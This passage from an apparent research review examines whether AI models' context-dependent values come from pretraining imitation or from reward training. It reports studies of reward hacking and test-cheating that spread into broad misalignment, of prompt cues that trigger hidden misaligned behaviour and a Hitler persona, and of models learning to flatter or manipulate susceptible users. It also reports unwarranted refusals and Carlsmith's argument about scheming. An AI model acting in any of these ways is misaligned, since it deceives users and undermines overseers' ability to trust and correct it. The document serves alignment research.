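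To see how long the difference lasts, they trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, before it had closed. In other runs, which used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, it took roughly 100,000 to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma. Even then, reward models built on Qwen, which leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma, differed from both.

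A pair of reward models from another team still showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 preferences. But that team's training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values. Christian and colleagues' method could have a milder form of the same problem, because they trained only a small set of added parameters (LoRA), and full training might have erased more of the gap. Their reward models also started from tuned versions of Llama and Gemma. The evidence that the difference comes from pretraining is that the base versions show it too, but this evidence depends on the assumption that those base versions hadn't learned from chatbots.

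Both this study and the one on polite speech measure how strongly a model holds its values, such as how much it favours freedom over love, but not how much that strength varies between kinds of prompt. A model could inherit a strong attachment to freedom and still express it identically in essays and forum posts. Murthy and colleagues posed their cake question from three points of view, but their training curves average the three together, so the curves don't show whether the differences between viewpoints grew or shrank.

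The distinction matters because, by the formula in the previous section, an inherited bias changes the log-odds gap between contexts only if the reward model's preference varies with the context. Such variation is plausible because a reward model begins as a language model that learned to predict different opinions in different contexts, but Christian and colleagues did not test for it.

Suppose the model that chooses A 75% of the time on forums and 35% of the time in the news is trained with a reward model built from the same base. The reward model's scores reflect the base model's probabilities as well as what it learned from human raters. Suppose the base model's influence moves A's log-odds in each context away from zero by half their original value. After training, the model chooses A 84% of the time on forums and 28% of the time in the news, and the log-odds gap grows from 1.72 to 2.58.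 The factor of one half is invented, but any positive factor widens the gap.

Reward training would make this model more inconsistent because the grader's scores would favour different values in different contexts. That difference would have come from pretraining, through the grader, and not from anything the raters asked for. An investigator who compared the model before and after reward training would see only that the inconsistency had increased, and could reasonably blame the reward.

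## What context-dependence does post-training add?

Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes denies simple sums that are correct, depending on how the question is worded. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) reports that the model said no all 20 times it was asked "Is 2+5=7?" but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Putting 2+5 in brackets also removed the error, yet the model said no in every trial of "Is this true: 2+5=7?" People disagree about countries and politics, but no group of writers denies a sum in one phrasing and accepts it in the next, so the model is unlikely to have learned this by predicting human writing.

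Murray and colleagues blame such errors on how developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, or chunks. One chunk trains the model to write code, another to refuse dangerous requests, another to correct users' mistakes. Each chunk has accidental regularities, such as a typical way of wording its prompts. If nearly all the formally worded prompts in the data are coding requests, the model may learn to respond to formal wording with code.

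The formula for imitation still applies, because supervised fine-tuning scores predictions the same way pretraining does. The types in the formula are now datasets instead of authors. When a prompt is worded like those in one dataset, the model gives the kind of answer that dataset contains. A developer can therefore create context-dependence with example answers alone, without any disagreement among internet writers or any reward.

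### Searching for misplaced behaviour

The team built a program called SURF to find such habits. It starts from a description of a fault, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a long list of prompt features, such as "The query is in Russian". A language model writes prompts that each combine up to five of these features, and the model under test answers them. A third model then scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the fault. Features of the prompts that drew the highest-scoring answers get more weight in the next round. A run typically tries about 360 prompts per round for up to 20 rounds.

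For each model and each fault, the team examined the search's final 75 prompts. Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini each gave an unwarranted refusal to all of its own 75, but Opus 4.5 did so for only 1%. These figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the search keeps the worst prompts it finds. The faults were repeatable, though. When the team reworded the top prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version, the failure rates fell only slightly and mostly stayed in the tens of per cent. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) made the Claude models' faults much rarer and harder to reproduce.

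Most of the faults concern behaviour more than values, such as writing code for someone who wanted a sentence, but a few come closer to values. One user wrote in Dutch about a severe cancer, a three-year-old son and debts of about €400,000, and asked which choice best fitted a list of principles that included "health optimization". Gemini 3 responded with a structured analysis that counted two of the principles against treatment. It was partly following the user's request for an analysis, but a model that treated the message as a plea for help might have weighed the situation quite differently. Google hasn't published Gemini's training data, so outsiders can't tell which examples, if any, taught it to respond like this.

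### From a habit back to its data

Such tracing is possible for Tülu 3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1, because its developer, Ai2, has released all of the post-training data. The team's second tool, TURF, works backwards from a bad answer. A language model first lists ten features of every prompt and ten features of every answer in the training data. TURF then identifies the features that make the bad answer bad, finds the 1,000 closest matches among the features of the training answers, and counts which kinds of prompt were paired with those answers. The suspected trigger is the feature with the highest count in the prompt that produced the bad answer.

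Tülu 3 sometimes answers a question about language with code when the question is formally worded. TURF linked this behavior to "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", which appeared in 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate", for example, occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. That dataset is a plausible cause, but the evidence is only correlational because the team did not retrain the model without it.

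They did retrain models to explain why Tülu 3 denies some true claims, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. A dataset of about 11,000 prompts teaches Tülu 3 to push back against users. About 250 of those prompts ask about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the example answers correctly deny the claim. Tülu 3 learned to deny true claims in the same format too. The team trained a series of models, varying the number of these examples and the number of correctly answered questions about real inventions. Removing the false inventions or adding real ones reduced the wrongful denials, while the models still rejected over 90% of false claims. Removing the rest of the push-back dataset also lowered the rate, so the 250 examples were not the only cause.

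In a more trivial case, the team could rule out pretraining as the source. Tülu 3 tends to end its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". Over 100,000 training examples follow this pattern, and 93% of those with the two-part format include the phrase. When the team deleted the phrase from the training data, the retrained models never used it. When they varied the share of examples that contained it, the models' use of the phrase rose and fell with that share, as expected of a predictor that reproduces proportions.

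So post-training data can create context-dependence that the base model did not have. But all of these data are supervised examples, and reward episodes of any length played no part in creating the habits.

The reward training that came afterwards generally did not remove the habits. Ai2 has released versions of Tülu 3 from after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimisation and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Murray and colleagues followed three habits through these stages, including a tendency to answer very briefly in Malay and Indonesian. Some grew stronger and some weaker, in ways the team could not predict.

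Tülu 3 also learned to use SymPy, a piece of mathematical software, more often when a prompt contains LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. In one of the mathematics datasets, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets, and 65% of the example answers use SymPy. Tülu 3 can't run SymPy, so it makes up the output. Adding meaningless LaTeX to ordinary word problems increased its use of SymPy by 50% and lowered its accuracy. Both effects persisted after reinforcement learning on mathematics, which should have discouraged the habit.

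Short episodes are a poor explanation for that persistence, because the model already loses reward on each problem it gets wrong. The reinforcement learning may have been too brief to remove the habit, or may have included too few prompts with LaTeX.

Uneven data don't always do this much damage. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) planted irrelevant features in training data, such as an unnecessary date in the correct answers. It compared Llama models trained with the planted feature in 10% or 90% of the examples. Accuracy often fell at 90%, but in some set-ups it hardly changed or even rose. Supervised fine-tuning held up better on questions about a document, and two preference-training methods held up better on arithmetic. The study measured accuracy, not values, but it gives reason to doubt that any one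 post-training method is especially prone to learning accidental cues.

### Broad misconduct behind a narrow cue

The habits in Tülu 3 are narrow, but in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, a cue changed much more of the model's behavior. They built on the finding that a model trained to write insecure code may also give hostile replies in unrelated conversations, and tested what happens when the harmful examples are mixed with good ones, as they would be in practice.

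In one experiment, the researchers wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of the poisonous and safe recipes, then asked eight general questions, each in an ordinary version and in a version that mentioned fish or the sea. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers (for example, harmful or malicious ones) to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip and to none about being bored on a road trip. When asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, but it never did so when the question didn't mention the industry. These questions had nothing to do with recipes, so the model had learned something broader than how to poison a fish dish.

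The effect was larger when the harmful part of the data was insecure code; the rest was helpful chat. The team tested the models on questions that were not about programming, with and without a system prompt that told them to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string.

| Share of insecure code in training | Prompt | GPT-4o, misaligned | GPT-4.1, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mix up to 90% | Plain question | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
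| 20% | Coding-style | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Coding-style | 25.0% | 43.3% |

When 20% of the training data is insecure code, the log-odds of a misaligned answer are higher for coding-style prompts than for plain questions, by more than 4.2 for GPT-4o and more than 3 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the coding-style prompt before this training, so the training created the gap. Anyone who tested these models only with plain questions would have judged them safe.

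The good examples contributed to the gap. When GPT-4o trains on insecure code alone, its misaligned answers rise from 20% to 65% if the prompt suggests coding, which is a log-odds gap of about 2. Chat examples almost eliminate the misconduct in ordinary conversation, where they apply, and do less where the prompt resembles code. The mixture therefore makes the model behave better overall and less consistently. (The 20% and 65% come from an earlier set of tests, so the comparison is rough.)

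Training on the good data afterwards had a different effect. The team gave models already trained on insecure code up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat. With the most chat data, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers fell to nearly zero on plain questions and to 0.41%, about ten times higher, with the coding-style prompt. That is a gap of about 2.3 in log-odds, close to the gap before the chat training. Rates this low make the estimate uncertain, but the pattern matches the earlier derivation for an equal push in both contexts.

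### Cues that developers add themselves

When developers know that some training examples show bad behaviour, they can add a line to those examples' prompts that makes the behaviour expected, such as "cheating is allowed in this exercise". The examples then give the model less evidence that the assistant is a cheat. This technique, called inoculation prompting, fits the persona selection model.

Dubiński and colleagues found that the added line can become a cue. They returned to the follow-up experiment in which users had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes and the trained model had seemed harmless. GPT-4.1 trained on these data was almost never misaligned on plain questions, but when the team wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed no such clear effect. So for GPT-4.1, the innocent explanation prevents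 misaligned answers only when the prompt doesn't resemble the training data.

A cue can also trigger the trained behavior when its meaning is reversed. The team trained copies of GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When later asked for their name in the format of the training questions, most of the trained models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the training instruction. Some also did so when told never to adopt any unexpected characters. The results varied greatly between training runs. A model that had learned about the assistant's character from the meaning of the instruction should have responded differently to the opposite instruction, so part of what these models learned was tied to the wording.

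All of these experiments also used supervised training, and Dubiński and colleagues state that they do not cover reinforcement learning. They did test two features of it, training on a model's own answers and training on written reasoning. They trained models on obvious lies written either by the model itself or by another model, with prompts that instructed the model to lie. With that instruction present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own lies and 21.6% after training on another model's. Training on its own outputs also lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1, but not for Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Reinforcement learning might therefore create weaker cues than these experiments did, at least in some models.

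### When the reward itself differs

Anthropic researchers MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) report a case that does involve reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models on coding tasks that could be passed by cheating. The models learned to cheat and became misaligned more broadly. The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on tests in which the model acted as an agent.

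The 70% is the share of the earlier misalignment that remained on the agentic test where the most survived, not the rate of bad answers. At least 30% therefore disappeared on every agentic test, even though the safety training consisted of chat. The benefit partly carried over from chat to agentic tasks, as one would expect when both use the same parameters.

This case shows that reward training can make a model behave differently in two contexts after it had misbehaved in both. It doesn't show that short episodes caused the difference. Agentic tests differ from chat in subject, format and tool use as well as length, and the safety training covered only chat, so the lack of agentic examples would explain the result. In terms of the earlier formula, good behaviour had a reward advantage only in chat, which widens the gap. To attribute the difference to length, researchers would have to give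 both kinds of task the same coverage in training and vary only how much output each score applies to.

Reward that varies with context is enough by itself to make a model's behaviour depend strongly on the prompt. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a forbidden behaviour only when the prompt contained a certain cue. The behaviour rose from 8% to 82% on new prompts with the cue and barely changed on prompts without it.

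Developers would seldom set such opposite rewards on purpose, but their users can supply them. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 language models of up to 14 billion parameters to satisfy simulated users. Half of the users rewarded harmful answers that pleased them, and the other half preferred sound advice. In one task, users asked political questions, and some were more satisfied if the answer matched their ideology. In another, users asked for advice. For example, a young user who worked as a model and wanted reassurance about smoking to stay thin received encouragement, while a cautious new parent who asked about smoking and stress received suggestions for relaxing without it.

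The political task is the experiment here that comes closest to this report's puzzle, because the model expresses different views depending on who is asking. The cause is also known, since the reward differed between the two groups of users. In a third task, where the model acted as a therapist, three of the Qwen models treated both groups alike at the start and diverged during training. Larger models discriminated less between users in the therapy task but more in the other two. Eshuijs and colleagues traced part of this reversal to how the model could identify the type of user. The therapy prompt openly described vulnerable users as vulnerable, while in the other two tasks the model had to infer the type of user from the style of the message, which larger models do better.

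Another language model simulated the users, and a second model often disagreed with its scores, so training on real users might produce different behavior. But few exploitable users would be needed. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which Eshuijs and colleagues built on, found that a model learned to single out such users even when they made up only 2% of the population.

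A model can treat users differently only if the prompt reveals something about them. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) compares training on user satisfaction when the users' traits are visible and when they are hidden. With visible traits, the model targeted the susceptible users. With hidden traits, it became more willing to endorse everybody, including users who asked for the opposite. The reward rule was the same in both cases, so whether it produced context-dependence or a uniform change of values depended on whether the traits were visible. Similarly, a model in pretraining could learn to imitate authors differently only if the text revealed something about them.

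### Where the released character comes from

The insecure-code dataset contains only code, yet a model trained on it may give dangerous medical advice or praise Nazis. This broader behavior must come partly from something other than those examples. The source is probably pretraining text, in which people who secretly sabotage software presumably do other bad things too.

An experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) supports an origin before the harmful training. The experiment used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, which the model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Misalignment rose only in the runs where the model learned to cheat. An inoculation prompt that described the cheating as acceptable prevented the rise.

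They then tried to change the model's view of cheating before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favorably and defended that view in debate. But once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models that had not been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model trained on other documents, which linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions, did adopt those positions after it learned to cheat.

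Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one, in this case between reward hacking and bad character. If they are right, reinforcement learning brought out a character that the model already associated with cheating. The second set of documents shows how text alone could create such an association, since training on them involved no rewards.

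The experiment doesn't prove that the old association came from pretraining, because the starting model had already been through Meta's post-training, which may have taught it to group cheating and harm together as things an assistant must avoid. Jose and Stastny also didn't compare chat with agentic tasks, so their work is evidence about where the bad character came from, but not about why it appears in one context and not another.

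Pretraining may supply a malicious character, and uneven post-training may then teach the model to play it when the prompt looks like code, much like the router that switches between Alice and Bob. A base model given the same coding-style prompt might not switch to the character, even though it could already play it.

### Do separate episodes matter here?

None of these experiments varied only the length of the reward episode. The Tülu 3 habits and the conditional misalignment came from supervised examples, which involve no reward episodes. Eshuijs and colleagues used reward but varied the users, the task and the model.

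There is also some evidence that training in separate episodes needn't lead to inconsistent preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 simple agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. In this part of the study, each training maze contained only one object, which the agent was rewarded for reaching, so it never had to choose between objects. The researchers then tested every pair from a set of 24 objects by putting both in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

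Each object got a single score per agent, much as Thurstone's model gives each outcome a utility. When fitted to three-quarters of the pairs, these scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the rest. The agents had mostly learned to value features, especially shapes, and applied those values to objects they had not seen before. So an agent can end up with a fairly coherent ranking that no episode rewarded, because the features it learned to value carry over from one maze to the next.

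These agents are small networks that take pictures of mazes as input, and they are very different from language models. Nothing in their mazes corresponds to a coding template or the name of a website. All the test mazes were of one kind, so the agents had no opportunity to rank the objects differently in different kinds of maze.

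## Does lengthening the episode make a model more consistent?

Suppose a model spends 50 steps on a program, reading files, editing code and running tests, and a grader scores only the finished program. At several steps the model must choose between making the program fast and making it easy to maintain. If it favours speed in one file and easy maintenance in the next, the parts may not fit together, which would lower the score. A single score for the whole task can therefore reward the model for making consistent decisions during it.

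But the score covers only that task, and the standard objective doesn't compare one trajectory (everything the model does in one episode) with another, however long the episodes are. The model can therefore prioritize speed throughout the coding task and still recommend prioritizing easy maintenance when a user asks in a chat.

Rewarding agreement within an episode may even widen the gap between contexts. Suppose a task involves five of these choices, and before training the model chooses speed 60% of the time in one kind of project and 40% of the time in another. Training then strongly rewards any program whose five choices agree, whether they favour speed or maintenance. By the earlier formula, equally rewarded programs keep their relative probabilities, so in the first kind of project the odds of five choices for speed rather than five for maintenance are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. After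 training, the model chooses speed all five times in 88% of projects of the first kind and 12% of the second. Its choices within each project now agree, but the log-odds gap between the two kinds has grown from 0.8 to 4.1. This calculation assumes that the five choices were independent before training. A real model's choices can depend on its earlier ones, so the effect would probably be smaller.

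A longer episode is more likely to make a model consistent if it contains several contexts. A model that runs a simulated shop for a year has to write adverts, letters to suppliers and accounts, and if its priorities changed with each kind of writing, the shop would probably lose money. A coding task of the same length might contain only code. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, makes a related distinction between the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and whether information persists between steps or sessions. A model with persistent notes could look up what it told a user yesterday and repeat it, even if it had never been trained to be consistent.

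### Do long tasks create lasting goals?

Carlsmith asks whether longer episodes make a model more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond the episode. A model must have such goals to engage in what he calls scheming, which is faking good behaviour during training to gain power. He imagines an episode that lasts a month. Training then penalises a model for ignoring consequences three weeks away, but events in the year five trillion still can't affect the gradient, just as they can't when an episode lasts five minutes.

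He still thinks longer episodes make these goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long tasks gets more practice in reasoning about distant consequences, which it could use to pursue a long-term goal. He also has a "very hazy" intuition, which he can't justify, that a model trained to care about a month is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one trained to care about five minutes. His argument about practice could also apply to consistency. Long tasks might teach a model to check each decision against earlier ones, and it might then do the same in a chat. That would help it keep to a plan, but it wouldn't necessarily give it the same opinions in a forum post and an essay.

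Carlsmith also describes how short episodes could train long-term goals. A developer who wants a model to maximise next year's profit can't wait a year for every score, but can reward behaviour today that looks likely to lead to profit. Similarly, a grader could encourage consistency by scoring a forum post partly on whether it agrees with the opinions the model expresses elsewhere. Training would then favour agreement between contexts even though every episode was a single answer. Carlsmith warns that a model trained on such assessments may learn to satisfy the assessor instead of pursuing the intended goal.

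*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, predicts that long tasks will have a larger effect. It argues that influencing the world over a long period, for example by running a company, requires a coherent agent with lasting goals, so enough reinforcement learning on such tasks will probably create one, while smaller amounts mostly bring out a persona the base model could already simulate. If so, long-horizon training could eventually override the variety a model learned from imitating many authors. The essay warns that a coherent agent may have bad goals, and says that developers had not yet done much of this training.

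One set of priorities that worked in most of a thousand long tasks might also be easier for a model to learn than a separate set for each, and it would be useful in new tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gives this some support. After post-training on long office workflows, an open model improved on two software-engineering benchmarks, although its training had included no software-engineering tasks. Habits such as keeping to a goal while repairing a mistake and checking results against evidence appeared in both kinds of work. The paper describes these observations as consistent with a broader mechanism of transfer but not proof of one, and some of the other changes may come from training that explicitly encouraged effort.

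But these are work habits, and a model can reuse them without having a settled opinion on whether Brazil has better vibes than the United States. Greater general capability doesn't seem to make such opinions more stable either, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had more significant shifts between writing tasks than any of the weaker models tested alongside it.

### Experiments that change the length

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) isolated length more carefully than most studies. The researchers built tasks with the same decision rules and reasoning structure, and varied only how many actions a model needed to finish. Their tests included Sudoku, web navigation and Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving blocked cars.

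Making tasks longer, with no other change, made training severely unstable. A model has more chances to go wrong in a long task, and when it does succeed, the reward doesn't show which of its decisions helped. Training improved when the model could combine several steps into one action or work through subgoals. Models trained on these shortened tasks could often complete longer ones without further training.

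Kim and colleagues measured the stability of training, success at the task and transfer to longer tasks. They neither rewarded consistent values nor measured any values, so their results don't show whether longer episodes make values more consistent. The results do show that training on short episodes can produce behaviour that works over a longer task. They also suggest that a model trained on longer episodes may simply have learned less, which would complicate any study of values.

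*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) found similar problems with web agents. It trained them to imitate only successful attempts, at several fixed horizons with otherwise identical settings. Agents with longer horizons learned more slowly and generally behaved more randomly, though they did better in complex environments that required exploration. Consistency again earned no reward. Because random answers hide small shifts, training on longer episodes could appear to reduce context-dependence when it had only added noise.

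In one experiment, a general disposition did change with length. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents that learned from trajectories of different lengths, labelled 4K to 16K. The 4K agents tended to give up too soon, those at around 12K persisted usefully, and the 16K agents persisted too long. On a web-scraping task, a 16K agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting fault, and broke the script while trying to fix the fault. In another task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts, averaging 13 rounds of action, and the 16K agent succeeded in three of eight, averaging 23. Eight attempts are too few to establish a difference in success, but the 16K agent's longer runs fit the general pattern.

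The 16K agents persisted whether or not the task called for it. This was a fault, although in a sense it made them more consistent across tasks. But persistence is not much like a preference between two countries or two lives, and all the tasks involved working at a computer terminal.

### When consistency is the reward

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) rewarded consistency directly in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. A model playing a depressed patient often seems cured after a few kind words, and they wanted to prevent this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play a character described in the prompt (a therapy patient, a student or a chat partner), while another model played the therapist, teacher or other chat partner.

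The reinforcement learning came after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. A larger Llama model judged whether each line fitted the character, and that judgment was the reward. The score below is the share of lines that fitted.

| Role | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
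| Patient | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

Reinforcement learning clearly helped with the student and the patient, but the chat partner had already reached 0.98 from example conversations alone. The gains also lasted in longer conversations. With training, the patient's score rose from 0.74 to 0.95 in conversations of 10 turns and from 0.57 to 0.88 in those of 60.

These results show what rewarding consistency can do, but they don't isolate the effect of length. The training data mixed conversations of 10 to 60 turns, and the team varied length only when testing the trained models. The reward also came from scoring each line against the same description, not from a single judgment of the whole conversation.

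The character also changed from one conversation to the next. In one, the model might be Casey, a student with social anxiety who apologises constantly, and in another Henry, a construction manager who thinks talking about feelings is a waste of time. The training therefore rewarded the model for staying the same within a conversation and for changing between conversations when the description changed. Abdulhai and colleagues leave consistency across several sessions to future work.

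They also measured whether each line agreed with the earlier ones. In two of the models they tested before training, this agreement rose in longer conversations while fidelity to the character fell. They suggest that once a model has drifted out of character, its new lines agree with one another. A reward based only on agreement between lines could therefore favour a patient who cheers up early and stays cheerful.

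### Drift within a long session

Finished models don't always behave consistently, even within one session. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations on transcripts of long coding sessions and found that many drifted from their usual assistant persona, especially in tone and in how they described themselves. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary, which coding tools do to save space, did not reliably restore the persona. In the main comparison the transcripts came from another model, so the results don't show how far each model would drift in a session of its own.

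A model can also follow its earlier behaviour too closely. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), an agent in a stock-trading simulation spent 15 steps trying to maximise profit. The researchers then instructed it to minimise emissions instead and ran it for 10 more steps. Some families of models drifted from the new goal much more than others. Recent models had generally drifted less in the original version of the simulation, where they had no such history to follow. An agent that keeps pursuing its old goal may look consistent only because it is continuing the pattern in its transcript, as an imitator continues in the voice of the text's apparent author.

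Some values seem to hold throughout a task. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents broke instructions that went against security or privacy more readily than they abandoned those two values. The pattern was clear in GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 but not in Grok Code Fast 1, which the paper suggests may have had weaker safety post-training. If so, these values held because of what developers rewarded in post-training rather than the length of the episodes.

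### Values before and after long-horizon training

No published study appears to have varied episode length while holding the reward and data fixed, and then measured a model's values across contexts. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) does measure values across contexts. It ranks the values of 14 models by which one each model favours when two conflict in a task, and checks whether the ranking holds when the software running the agent changes. But it tests finished models and doesn't compare them before and after long-horizon training.

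Khursheed and colleagues come closer to testing this. Before their main experiment, they trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones, and American companies to foreign ones. The model had neither preference before this training, and almost always chose accordingly after it. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning to train two versions of the model to fix software bugs. The cheese preference mostly survived, but the two versions chose the American company only 59.5% and 77% of the time.

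The formula for separate prompts predicts that training on bug fixes would not change this preference, so the decline is further evidence that training on one kind of task affects others. But the same preference also declined in control runs that used only single-turn prompts and didn't reward misbehaviour. In those runs it ended between 18.8% and 89%, while the preference for cheese stayed at 90% or above. The single-turn runs used different prompts and rewards, and some began at an earlier stage of the character training, so we can't tell from the two sets of figures whether episode length made a difference.

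Another of their experiments shows how separate a model's behavior in chat and coding can remain. The team rewarded cheating in coding tasks of up to 32 tool calls, and mixed in single-turn questions where they rewarded the model for following its written rules, including one against gaming evaluations. On single-turn tests, the two versions trained this way gamed the stated measure in 26% and 24% of cases, compared with 37% for versions whose extra questions were ordinary chat. On coding tests, they cheated at least as often as the ordinary-chat versions. Training on long episodes didn't make the models apply the rule equally in chat and coding, though the rewards in the two settings also conflicted.

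The decline in the preference for America is especially relevant because this preference resembles the country rankings that shift between a Reddit post and an essay. But Khursheed and colleagues measured it by asking the model to choose between companies, and didn't compare its choices across writing tasks. So the fall from nearly 100% to 59.5% shows that the preference weakened, but not whether it became more or less dependent on context.

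## What evidence would tell the two explanations apart?

If a finished assistant's values shift with the prompt, either explanation could be right, because the assistant has been through both pretraining and reward training. To tell the explanations apart, we need evidence from cases where they predict different results. Context-varying reward has its own column in the table because it can act at any episode length.

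| Observation | Imitation | Short episodes | Context-varying reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage at which the gap first appears | Pretraining | Reward training | Reward training |
| What the answers in a context resemble | The views of people who write in that context | No particular source | The answers that graders preferred there |
| Gap between contexts absent from post-training | Large wherever their usual authors differ | Small, unless they resemble trained contexts | Small, unless they resemble trained contexts |
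| Effect of making the reward the same in every context | None | None | The gap shrinks |
| Effect of longer episodes, with nothing else changed | None | The gap shrinks | None |
| A finished assistant's choices vary with context (fits all three) | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| More capable models shift more (fits all three) | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The column on short episodes covers the strong claim, that rewarding a model over short episodes creates inconsistency. A weaker claim is that short episodes only preserve inconsistency from pretraining. Its predictions match those of the imitation explanation in every row except the one on longer episodes.

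Timing is the easiest of these to check. Because a gap that first appears during supervised fine-tuning counts against both explanations, researchers need a checkpoint from between fine-tuning and reward training, and preferably several from within each stage. *Value Drifts* uses two measures to track such changes. "Drift magnitude" is the change in the probability of a stance over a stage, and "drift time" is the fraction of the stage that passes before that probability nears its highest or lowest point. In that paper, fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and that probability had nearly peaked after 9% of the training. The same measures would work for the log-odds gap between a forum prompt and an essay prompt.

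The WildChat result also shows a model's values matching its post-training data. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended to stay neutral on such questions, and the Llama model trained on them became neutral too. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, hardly changed its neutrality but made it more supportive of immigration.

For each genre, such as forum posts, researchers would need to measure how often real examples favour Brazil and how often the examples in the post-training data do. If both usually favour Brazil, a model that does the same could have learned it from either. If people favour Brazil 70% of the time and the training examples only 30%, the model's choice would help show which it learned from. When post-training uses rewards, there are no example texts to count, but researchers can run the grader on matched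 pairs of answers and see which country it scores higher in each genre.

Researchers could run a sharper test in contexts that post-training left out, if they can find any. For example, a developer's post-training data may contain no parish newsletters, though the internet has plenty. If the model imitates authors, its newsletters should express what newsletter writers tend to think. If it learned its values from rewards, it should treat a newsletter like the most similar genre in post-training, perhaps a news article. The test works only if newsletter writers and journalists disagree.

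A uniform reward can change which authors a model imitates, so making the reward uniform may not cleanly remove one cause. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on mixtures of mathematics text that included solutions in several recognisable formats. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the format. The models consistently came to favour a single format. One model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in a simpler one, and within one pass through the problems it had switched mostly to the simpler one. When the team doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, a new model settled on that format instead, even though it was less accurate that way.

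Even if each format had come with its own opinions, this reward would have left the model with one set. So a gap that shrinks under a uniform reward may still have come from imitation. For a fair test, the reward must also not favor imitating one type of author over another.

### A controlled experiment

Researchers could train small models from scratch, because finished models differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate a cause. They could vary three things separately: whether the context predicts the author in the pretraining text, whether the reward is uniform or varies with the context, and whether an episode contains one decision or several. Two settings for each would give eight combinations.

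The pretraining text would come from two invented types of author. Given a set of choices, one type picks option A 80% of the time and the other 30%, as in the earlier example. They write in eight genres, four informal and four formal. In one version of the text, the first type writes 90% of the informal documents and 10% of the formal ones. In the other version, each type writes half of the documents in every genre. Both versions contain the same authors and the same amount of each genre, so they differ only in whether genre indicates the author's type.

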